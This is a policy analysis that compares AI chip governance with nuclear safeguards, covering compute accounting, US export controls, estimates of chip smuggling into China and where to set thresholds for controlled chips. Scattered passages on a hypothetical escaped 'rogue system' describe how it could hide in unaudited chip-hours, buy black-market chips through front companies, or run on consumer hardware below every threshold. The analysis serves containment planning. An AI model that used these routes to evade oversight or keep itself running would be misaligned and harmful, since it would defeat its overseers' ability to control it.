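Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units. It takes roughly 5,000 units to turn natural uranium into enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. If each centrifuge supplies one unit a year, about the output of Iran's oldest model, a plant with 5,000 centrifuges needs a year and a plant with 20,000 needs three months. Either plant can then use the same centrifuges to enrich uranium for another bomb.

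The calculation for chips has the same form:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate × utilization × time

Utilization is the fraction of their peak rate that the chips achieve. An H100 has a peak rate of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers, so at 40% utilization it performs about 1.25×10^22 FLOP in a year. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes about 8,000 H100-years, the figure given earlier. The table shows how long different numbers of chips would take to perform 10^26 FLOP.

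| H100s | Power needed | Time to perform 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 63 | 0.08 MW | 127 years |
| 1,000 | 1.2 MW | 8 years |
| 5,000 | 6 MW | 19 months |
| 8,000 | 10 MW | 1 year |
| 32,000 | 38 MW | 3 months |
| 100,000 | 120 MW | 1 month |

The power figures assume 1.2 kilowatts per chip, as in Scher and Thiergart's example. Epoch expects to miss many sites below 100 megawatts, and only the last row is above that level. So a single building could hold enough chips to train a strong 2026 model in three months and still be fairly hard to find from public sources.

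The times in the table may also be too long. As far as Epoch AI can tell, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which an H100's peak rate is twice as high. If utilization stayed at 40%, the same run would take 4,000 H100-years instead of 8,000. Better training methods also keep reducing the total compute a developer needs.

An owner of 32,000 chips can start another run after three months and complete four in a year. A limit on the number of chips therefore means little unless it also specifies a period of time. The length of a run also affects how often inspectors should visit. The IAEA aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, because a prepared state could soon turn it into bomb parts. With chips, the deadline depends on how many are missing. Inspectors who come once a year would be in time to stop a run on 5,000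 stolen H100s, but a run on 100,000 would have ended eleven months earlier. Inspectors would also have to add up small losses at different sites, in case the same group was behind them.

But a developer can break a limit on training without moving any chips. It can do the forbidden run at a declared site between permitted jobs, and inspectors checking serial numbers would find every chip where it should be. Scher and Thiergart therefore discuss tracking what chips do as well as where they are. The operator would log the jobs on each chip, inspectors would verify the log, and the operator would have to show that too few chip-hours were left over for a violation.

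A site with 100,000 H100s has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million of them, or 8%. To rule out such a run, the operator would have to account convincingly for more than 92% of the chips' time. That might be possible at one site, but the run would be too small to find in a world total, since it takes about 8,000 H100-years, one part in 2,000 of what 16 million H100-equivalents can do in a year. Operators therefore have to account for chip-hours site by site, and inspectors have to compare sites in case someone has split a run among them.

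Verifying the logs is the hard part. Inspectors could repeat some of the declared jobs on other computers to check that the results match, but Scher and Thiergart point out that this needs a data center that both sides trust with their secrets, and that none exists yet. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) instead provides for continuous on-site verification of how declared sites use their chips, and compares this with the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance. Where inspectors can't be confident that nobody is using the chips for prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off.

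This kind of accounting would be much better at catching a secret training run than at catching a rogue system that is only keeping itself running. One copy of the ten-trillion-weight model on 63 H100s would use about 550,000 chip-hours a year, or 0.06% of the time available at the 100,000-chip site. An operator could account for 99.9% of its chip-hours, and that copy could still fit in the remaining 0.1%. To find it, inspectors would have to check who started each job.

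Chips are less dangerous than fissile material in one respect. They provide computing over time, and nobody can store unused chip-hours, whereas someone who hides plutonium loses nothing by waiting to use it. If police recover 32,000 stolen chips after a month, the thieves have had a month of computing, about a third of the run in the example. The partly trained weights may be useful, but the thieves can't finish the run without more chips.

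### How fast an uncounted stock would wear out

Chips also break. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data gives a typical lifespan of 3 to 6 years. Epoch AI says exact figures are controversial, and it thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier still work.

Large training runs give some idea of how often chips fail. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost chips at a rate of about 9% a year. Some chips were probably usable again after a restart or repair, so the rate of permanent loss was probably lower.

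That suggests chips can last longer than 3 to 6 years, a figure that is probably low because owners retire many chips before they break. Newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a cloud company with limited power has good reason to replace old ones that still work. A group with a secret stock and no way to buy more would keep using its old chips. Without spare parts, it would lose the use of some working chips when power supplies, fans or network equipment failed, though it could repair one broken server with parts from another.

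Suppose that 32,000 H100s are missing from the register and fail at a steady rate. If they last three years on average, half would fail within about two years, and the whole stock would supply 96,000 chip-years in total, enough for twelve runs of 10^26 FLOP. If they last six years on average, half would fail within about four years, and the stock would supply enough for twenty-four runs. If the only losses were the 9% a year suggested by Meta's figures, half the chips would still work after seven years.

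These figures are rough because they assume a steady failure rate, while real hardware tends to fail more often when it is new and when it is old. Even so, they show that a planner can count on hidden chips failing eventually, whereas the main isotope in hidden plutonium has a half-life of 24,000 years. But chips fail too slowly for this to help in an emergency. With an average life of six years, about 14,000 of the 32,000 chips would still be running after five years, and could complete the same training run in seven months.

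## Keep chips from the wrong buyers

Hidden chips can work for years, so denying compute works best if the wrong buyers never receive them. Nuclear exporters try to achieve this by agreeing on what to withhold and from whom. The closest equivalents for AI chips are the export controls that the United States has imposed since October 2022, mainly on China. Their record shows how well a government can exclude a determined buyer.

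### Few makers, many sellers

AI chips have a more concentrated supply chain than the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, each of which has at least six makers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) adds that the chip companies are in five friendly places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, by contrast, has to get 48 governments to follow its rules.

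Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives market shares as of July 2026:

| Step | Who leads | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Fabrication of the most advanced logic chips | Plants in Taiwan | 92% |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory | TSMC | 90% |
| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three makers | 57% |
| Chip design software | Top three firms | 74% |
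| AI chips | Nvidia | 86% |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three firms | 63% |

The figure for Taiwan's share is shaky because it comes from a 2021 study, and Nvidia's share of new compute is probably well below 86%. A plan that covered only Nvidia would miss Google's TPU chips, which Broadcom ships. Epoch AI estimates that these shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a quarter of what the whole industry was adding each quarter.

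Control over who gets a chip is strongest at the factory and weakens with every resale. Before a chip runs in a data center, it may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a small cloud company, any of which could sell it to someone else.

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu notes that gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost, so the danger is losing the supply rather than paying more for it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors and cloud infrastructure, and China as dominant in critical raw materials. Governments that withhold chips from China should therefore expect it to withhold something in return.

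### Four years of rules and workarounds

The first American rule, issued on October 7, 2022, restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 that stayed within the limits. In October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the limits in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which ended sales of both chips and blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they took delivery. Nvidia then designed the much weaker H20. Commerce restricted that too in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted imports of it.

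Other rules targeted the inputs to Chinese chips. A December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory and, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, gave exporters eight new "red flags" of suspicious deals. The next month, Commerce told chip foundries to check more carefully who was placing orders, because a Chinese designer can order through a shell company. Commerce did not fully enforce the foundry rule until November 2026.

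Washington has also loosened the controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption against certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. The rule capped shipments of a product to China at half of its American sales and required buyers to screen out unauthorized remote users. The change opened the way for exports of Nvidia's H200. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. But Grunewald's *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (2026) estimates that only about 40,000 had entered mainland China by November.

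### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling, puts the total at 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first started with the diversions alleged in indictments and news reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this total for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled it up to account for undetected smuggling. The scaling affects the estimate most and is the least certain step. Epoch AI guesses that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, but concedes that it can't rule out 10% or 80%. The second method multiplied the number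 of black-market vendors by their likely sales. The first method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. These estimates are reassuringly close, although they rely on some of the same cases.

Other estimates are similar in size. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, gave a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024 alone. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, which would be about 1.25 million H100s at 1.2 kilowatts per chip. Their figure also covers most of another year.

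Customs data are also evidence of large-scale smuggling. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such mismatches are normal, as Nanos and colleagues admit, and many servers contain no AI chips. But they calculate that the servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers.

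Far fewer chips can be traced individually through documents. C4ADS's *Covert Compute* (2026) found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the flow because they include only chips named in the documents. The estimates of hundreds of thousands of chips therefore depend heavily on inference.

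The 660,000 H100-equivalents of smuggled compute would make about twenty fleets, each large enough to train a strong 2026 model in three months. Nvidia has called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is defensible as a share of world compute, about 3%, but the absolute number matters more for a denial plan.

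Nuclear suppliers have had similar trouble. In 2003 Western governments intercepted the BBC China, a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. A factory in Malaysia had made the parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which sent them through Dubai. Libya would still have needed to assemble thousands of centrifuges and run them for months or years to make enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Smuggled AI servers can start work once they have power, cooling and a network, so a delay in intercepting them matters more.

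### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that bought Nvidia servers and rented them out from data centers in Southeast Asia. Grunewald, drawing on reports by Bloomberg, the New York Times and others, writes that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. Its customers included Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting to them was generally legal at the time, as long as neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China.

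Megaspeed allegedly also sent chips to China. In late 2025 Nvidia audited the company at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips. Another 50,000, or 37% of the chips Megaspeed had received, were what nuclear accounting calls "unaccounted for". Epoch AI puts their capacity at about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it didn't say how many it had found there. Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the missing chips may have reached China.

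Megaspeed's ownership raised questions much earlier. McGuire writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that a newly registered Singapore entity took ownership of the company three weeks after the October 2023 rule blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. Megaspeed had no customers and ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, but later bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. C4ADS thinks its ultimate owners may have ties to China. In June 2025, Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

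Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Commerce decided on November 23, 2026, to put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology. The listing is an administrative judgment about risk and doesn't establish that the 50,000 chips went to China. At a Senate hearing on December 3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not say how many chips Megaspeed had received.

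Nuclear suppliers would have asked for more before shipping. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, the buyer's government must promise that reactors and enrichment equipment will not serve a weapons program, and the buyer's country must normally have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. For AI chips, a company address in Singapore was enough. The seller carried out the audit about two years after the first purchases. A register of serial numbers, or chips that could report their own location, might have settled the matter much sooner.

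### The rule of November 19, 2026

As late as August 2026, Chinese companies were forbidden to buy certain Nvidia chips but could legally rent them in Thailand or Malaysia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays an estimate that foreign cloud services would give China the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The Commerce Department had trouble stopping this because its export powers concern the movement of goods. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported doubts about whether the department could police cloud contracts at all.

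The November rule works around the problem by controlling the chips that go into a data center rather than the rental. A company now needs a license to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies from China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A company counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is headquartered in China.

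"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Each chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centers count as one, which makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work between sites. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions".

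The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Commerce secretary found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Buyers with an American parent company are exempt, but the exporter must report the sale. The rule also repeals a January 2025 export control on certain model weights. That control was part of a wider rule that the Trump administration had already said it would not enforce.

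Suppliers reacted within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for related projects, and that data center operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Large companies are easier to influence than smugglers because they have a lot to lose.

Chinese companies can still build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, and McGuire notes that sellers need no license to supply a Chinese firm's American affiliate. One such affiliate, Aivres, was a primary supplier to Megaspeed.

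Congress may add to the rule. On December 5, McGuire expected three measures to pass by the end of the year. One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would ban exports to China of ASML's immersion lithography machines, which are a generation behind its extreme ultraviolet machines. The House has also passed a bill that would give Commerce explicit authority over remote access, though Stanciuc reported in August that the Senate still had to pass it.

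### How large a gap the controls can hold

China can also get around the controls by making its own chips, but so far it makes few. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, about 1–2% of the 6.89 million expected from American companies. Huawei's newest chip still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. That is hard to reconcile with Feith's figures, which imply that a hundredfold increase would roughly match or exceed American production in 2026. The Council must be assuming a lower starting point for Huawei or much higher Nvidia output.

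Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes some of China's weakness in compute to controls on chipmaking equipment, which make production at scale more expensive. Memory is another bottleneck, but it may ease first. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* predicts that China will stop depending on foreign memory suppliers in 2027 or 2028.

Rhodium Group modeled how these uncertainties could affect the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In the first scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent compute through the big American cloud companies. In the second, the government enforces its controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licenses.

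| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deal with China | 7x | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

Enforcement makes a large difference in 2027. By 2030 Chinese production matters at least as much, because strict controls with fast growth in that production leave the same gap as a deal with slow growth. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely, with Anthropic lobbying for tighter controls and Nvidia's Huang arguing that they only speed up China's self-reliance. The Institute for Progress had earlier forecast that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI compute as China in 2026, but it assumed a complete export ban and no smuggling.

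Even a wide gap leaves the trailing state with a lot of compute. If the United States has about 36 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, a twelvefold gap would leave Chinese firms with 3 million, more than ninety times the number needed for a three-month training run of 10^26 FLOP. Controls on this scale can keep a rival behind but not below a fixed level of capability.

### Whether anything in AI is excludable

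Horowitz and Kahn argued in AI Frontiers in June 2025 that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. After four years of controls, their argument looks stronger in one respect, because estimates of smuggling have grown since they wrote. In September 2024, Belfield could still write that most assessments found diversion small and insignificant. Horowitz and Kahn add that controls give the excluded country a reason to develop substitutes, and that nobody will need restricted chips for most purposes if freely available models are good enough.

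But they also accept that export controls delay competitors, which defenders of the controls consider reason enough to have them. Nuclear controls did not stop Pakistan or North Korea either, though they made both programs slower and more expensive. Exclusion can be partial, and in AI it shows up partly in higher prices. In two smuggling cases for which Epoch AI lists both the price paid and the manufacturer's price, buyers in China paid about 1.3 and 2 times the manufacturer's price. A government can afford that for chips it badly wants, but it gets fewer chips for its money.

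Chips are also easier to control than uranium in one respect. Belfield observes that they are hard to stockpile usefully, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. A country that smuggled enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in 1990 would still have enough today, but a country that wants to stay at the frontier of AI has to keep smuggling chips, and each new purchase gives investigators another chance to catch it. This helps only against an adversary that needs to stay near the frontier.

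### An adversary with no country

The American controls sort buyers by nationality. Exporters check where the chips are going, where the customer has its headquarters and who owns it. A rogue system has no headquarters and needn't be near China, so it could pass all three checks by acting through an ordinary company. It could also rent chips instead, and the new remote-access rule would apply only if its front company counted as Chinese.

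*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) concludes that containing a dangerous model after training may be prohibitively difficult because so few chips can run it. The ten-trillion-weight model fits on 63 H100s, and the black market in China already handles larger orders. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. The 56 chips in C4ADS's university records cost about $30,000 each, so 63 would cost roughly $1.9 million. A control that doubled that price would stop very few of the buyers who could pay the original one.

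In one way, it is easier to keep chips from a rogue system than from a state. China can respond to a ban by building its own chip industry, with its own engineers, factories and mines. A system without territory can't do that, at least not within the months that matter in an emergency, so it depends on chips that people have made and installed. To train a successor, it would need a large data center whose owner was deceived, complicit or unable to regain control.

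The contest with China also affects how many chips sit outside any shared register. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may leave no records for investigators to follow. If a rogue system were running on some of them, American officials would not know whom to contact. The Chinese government might know, since selling restricted chips is legal inside China and owners have less reason to hide them from their own government. Cutting off the rogue system's compute would then require cooperation from China, the country the export controls were designed to exclude.

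## Draw the line between controlled and ordinary chips

Registers, inspections and export licenses all need a definition of the chips they cover. Buyers can get around a definition that is too narrow by using slightly weaker chips, while one that is too broad restricts chips used by gamers and weather forecasters. Governments have had the same problem with uranium since the 1950s.

### How uranium got its 20% line

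The IAEA classes uranium with 20% or more uranium-235 as direct use material, meaning someone could make a bomb from it without enriching it further. Uranium below 20% is indirect use material. Weapons grade is a second, less formal line. *The categorisation of nuclear material in the context of integrated safeguards*, a paper from Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT), puts it at 93%.

The 20% figure began as a compromise. Brown and Glaser, in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*, trace it to a 1954 memo by Lawrence Hafstad of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who had to recommend what fuel the country could export for research reactors. Hafstad considered uranium at 10% safe in any quantity. For higher levels, he gave a rough formula for the least uranium that could produce a one-kiloton explosion:

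kilograms of uranium = 2 / C^1.7

C is the fraction of uranium-235. The formula gives 31 kg at 20% and 2.3 kg at weapons grade. Hafstad thought a bomb made of 20% uranium would "require the utmost ingenuity", but he didn't rule it out. He apparently accepted 20% because a lower limit would have made the reactors worse and more expensive. He proposed that no country should hold more than the amount given by the formula.

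The limit on quantity soon failed, because a single mid-sized research reactor held 20–30 kg. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% enrichment limit too and began exporting weapon-grade fuel, nearly 18 tons of it by 1978. The United States then started a program to develop fuels enriched below 20%, so that research reactors could give up highly enriched uranium.

The line has worked since then mainly because few civilian users need anything above it. Ordinary reactor fuel and bomb material are so far apart in enrichment that a line at 30% or 40% would have separated them almost as well. The research reactors were the main exception, and governments paid to supply them with new fuel.

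That gap is now starting to fill. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) report that most designers of a new generation of small reactors want fuel at 19.75%, just below the line. They estimate that uranium above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to a tonne of 19.75% fuel could make a bomb to match the one dropped on Hiroshima. They recommend a limit of 10–12% for power reactors, or much stricter guarding above it. A reply, *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium* (2024), calls their argument unconvincing and says they almost completely dismissed the harm to civilian nuclear technology. NNSA (2025), the American nuclear security agency, says both sides asked for an official risk study. IPFM's *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability* (2025) reported that the agency planned to commission one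 from the National Academies.

The IAEA also has a measure with no sharp cutoff. It calculates "effective kilograms" by multiplying the weight of enriched uranium by the square of its enrichment. A tonne of 4% reactor fuel counts as 1.6 effective kilograms, and a tonne of 90% enriched uranium counts as 810. Chip rules could use a similar sliding scale, with light obligations for small owners and heavy ones for large owners.

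### Five places to draw a line for chips

Gaming and data center chips overlap in performance, whereas a gap separates reactor fuel from bomb material. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card from 2025, scores about 6,700 on the US measure of processing performance, compared with about 5,000 for the A100, the data center chip that the first export rule was meant to restrict.

| Line based on | Example | What it lets through | Harmless use it catches |
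| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peak performance of a chip | Score of 4,800 (US, 2022) | Larger numbers of slower chips | The fastest gaming cards |
| Performance density (score per square millimeter of chip) | 5.92 (US, 2023) | Big chips made deliberately slow | Small, efficient chips for ordinary computers |
| Memory bandwidth (how fast a chip reads its memory) | 6,500 GB per second (US, 2026) | Machines with a lot of slower memory | Scientific simulation |
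| Cluster size | About 760 H100s (US, November 2026) | Enough chips to run a large model | Supercomputers for weather or physics |
| Total FLOP used in training | 10^25 (EU AI Act) | Running any finished model, even a stolen one | Large training runs for safe products |

Chip designers, like reactor designers, build right up to a legal limit. The first American rule controlled chips based on both their peak performance and the speed of the links between them. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the arithmetic speed and sold the result in China as the A800. The Commerce Department then dropped the test for links and added one for performance density, so that a company couldn't split one forbidden chip into several permitted ones. On its own, the density test would have caught many gaming cards, so the rule exempts chips that have a performance score below 4,800 and aren't designed or marketed for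 data centers. Nvidia's best gaming card at the time scored about 5,300, and the company made a slightly slower version for China.

A bigger mistake was that the rule, which was designed to slow down training, left on sale a chip that was arguably better than the banned H100 for running a large model. That chip, Nvidia's H20, scored 2,368, just under a limit of 2,400, and had only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed. But it had 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, and could read it about 20% faster. A chip has to read a model's active weights from memory for each token it writes, so bandwidth often limits how fast the model can answer. The larger memory also means that the ten-trillion-weight model from earlier sections fits on 53 H20s, compared with 63 H100s. Anyone planning against a rogue system should therefore pay more attention to memory than to peak performance.

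Limits on cluster size have a similar weakness. Just under 760 H100s could hold about a dozen copies of the ten-trillion-weight model. The draft treaty on superintelligence mentioned earlier sets a much lower limit of 16 H100s, which would cover any H100 cluster able to hold that model. But 16 H100s can still hold a model of about 2.5 trillion weights.

Total FLOP measures the amount of computation performed, not a property of the chip, so a customs officer can't use it to decide whether a chip is controlled. It works better as a trigger for oversight of developers. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, proposes outside testing of models above a compute threshold for four dangers, including loss of control. Testing could stop a dangerous model from being released, but it wouldn't affect a rogue system that already has a copy of its own weights.

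### Capable processors outside data centers

Nvidia's Jensen Huang told a Stanford class that a billion people have the company's graphics processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. His figure is a round number from someone who sells the chips, and most of them are weak. But if 100 million were gaming cards with 3% of an H100's speed, roughly that of a mid-range card from 2023, together they would equal 3 million H100s, far more than a large training run needs. Manufacturers also sell over a billion smartphones a year, and a good one can run a small model with several billion weights.

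Nobody could use all this hardware for one big training run. Common training methods take about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a gaming card with 32 gigabytes can train a model of only about 2 billion weights by itself. The cards would also have to keep exchanging results. In ordinary training of a model with 10 billion weights, each processor or group of processors shares about 20 gigabytes of updates at every step. An H100's links can move that much in under a tenth of a second. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits per second needs 27 minutes, so the uploads alone would take five years for 100,000 steps.

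Running a model across ordinary machines is much easier. Each machine can hold some of the model's layers and pass its result, only tens of kilobytes per token, to the next one. In 2025 Apple began selling a desktop computer, the Mac Studio, with up to 512 gigabytes of memory for about $10,000. Ten of them could barely hold the ten-trillion-weight model. They would read about 650 gigabytes of weights for every token, at 0.8 terabytes per second, so the model would write slightly more than one token per second. That is a fiftieth of the speed assumed earlier, but it comes to about 80,000 words a day. The model would read long documents very slowly and could hardly do anything that required quick reactions. Still, a rogue system could survive this way on computers far below every chip threshold in the table.

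### Training across scattered sites

Developers have found ways to train with far less communication. In late 2024 the startup Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. Each site trained for 100 steps before sharing its updates and compressed them before sending, which together cut the traffic about 400-fold. The run used roughly 6×10^22 FLOP, about 1/1,700 of the compute used to train a strong 2026 model.

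In 2025 the company used scattered computers for reinforcement learning on a model with 32 billion weights. This kind of training suits them better because most of the work is running the model to produce attempts at a problem, which the machines can do separately. In March 2026 the group Covenant AI released a model with 72 billion weights that volunteers had trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That is nearly 5×10^23 FLOP, still only about 1/200 of 10^26.

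These projects weaken any limit on cluster size, because they show that a developer can split a run among sites that each stay below it. They don't show that gaming cards can replace a data center, since the participants in both runs that started from scratch used servers with data center chips, which a register could cover. Scattered training therefore strengthens the case for tracking individual chips as well as large buildings. A rogue system that used scattered training to build a successor would have to control many servers for months, which would be slow and conspicuous.

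### Three objections to drawing a line at all

Klyman and Piliero object that AI lacks nuclear technology's sharp divide between civil and military use. They point out that a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, while the AI system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

The nuclear divide is less clean than they claim. The United States exported tons of weapon-grade uranium for civilian research, and France extracts plutonium to make reactor fuel. Governments created part of the divide by moving civilian users away from the dangerous material. They can't do the same with AI, because the largest users of advanced chips are ordinary businesses whose products need them. A chip threshold can identify the owners with enough compute to deserve inspection, but inspectors would need other evidence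 to determine which of them is doing harm.

The second objection, which Horowitz and Kahn made in AI Frontiers, is that AI gains value by degrees while a bomb is all or nothing. They allow that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting advantage, but they consider the idea unproven.

A limit can be useful even on a gradual scale. Hafstad's formula is also a smooth curve, and governments still picked a point on it. But someone who stays just below a chip limit gives up very little, so the limit slows people down without stopping them. A rogue system does face one fairly sharp threshold, which is the memory needed to hold the model. If the available machines have less, it runs extremely slowly or has to use a smaller model. A planner can calculate this threshold for each model, but it changes whenever developers make models smaller.

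The third objection is that chip controls broad enough to work would be draconian. A government can guard the uranium in a power station and ignore what people do with the electricity. Chips, like electricity, are general-purpose, so checking how people use them means looking into the work of companies, scientists and private individuals. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about uses unrelated to AI, including molecular simulation, seismic searches for oil and gas, and designing the masks that print chips. Critics also fear that whoever ran the controls could use them to stay in power.

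How intrusive the controls are depends mostly on where the line is. On the trend described earlier, the world will have a little over 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. A line at 32,000 H100s could then apply to at most about 1,600 clusters, a line at 63 to at most about 800,000, and a line at eight, a single server, to at most a little over 6 million. The real numbers would be lower because many chips sit in very large clusters, but a lower line would still cover far more clusters.

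Sastry and colleagues respond to this worry by restricting their proposals to large-scale AI compute and leaving small-scale and non-AI computing alone. They concede that some dangerous models may need too little compute to be covered. That limitation is reasonable if the aim is to watch for secret training programs, but it is a serious gap in a plan against a rogue system, because a copy of the system could run on the compute they leave alone. Lowering the inspection threshold to 63 chips would close part of the gap, but few democracies would accept the intrusion. A sliding scale seems more realistic, with inspectors at the biggest sites and as little as a customer identity check for a rented server.

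### The argument between Amodei and Huang

In January 2026, after Washington opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, Dario Amodei told Bloomberg at Davos that the decision was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’*). *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) uses the same comparison against the argument that America wins when the world runs on American technology. Amodei likens this to selling North Korea the weapons and then boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. The blogger Zvi quotes the passage with approval in *On The Adolescence of Technology*.

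When Patel put the comparison with enriched uranium to him in April, Huang called it "a lousy analogy". He later said "We're not enriched uranium", adding that Nvidia's product is a chip and that the Chinese can make their own. At Stanford he said he recommends Nvidia's processors to his own children and wouldn't recommend atomic bombs to anybody.

Both men have money at stake. Nvidia wants the Chinese market back, and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who are short of compute. But Nvidia is also a major investor in Anthropic, according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026). Before the H200 decision, Anthropic's representative Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China could catch up.

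Huang is right that a chip isn't a bomb. An H200 is closer to a centrifuge, and Amodei's comparison with North Korea leaves out all the work a buyer still has to do with the chip. Amodei has since used milder comparisons for AI itself. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he likens current systems to cars, airplanes and drugs, and says the most powerful ones may later look more like weaponizable nuclear materials. He still wants democracies to deny chips to their adversaries, and that policy doesn't depend on the North Korea comparison.

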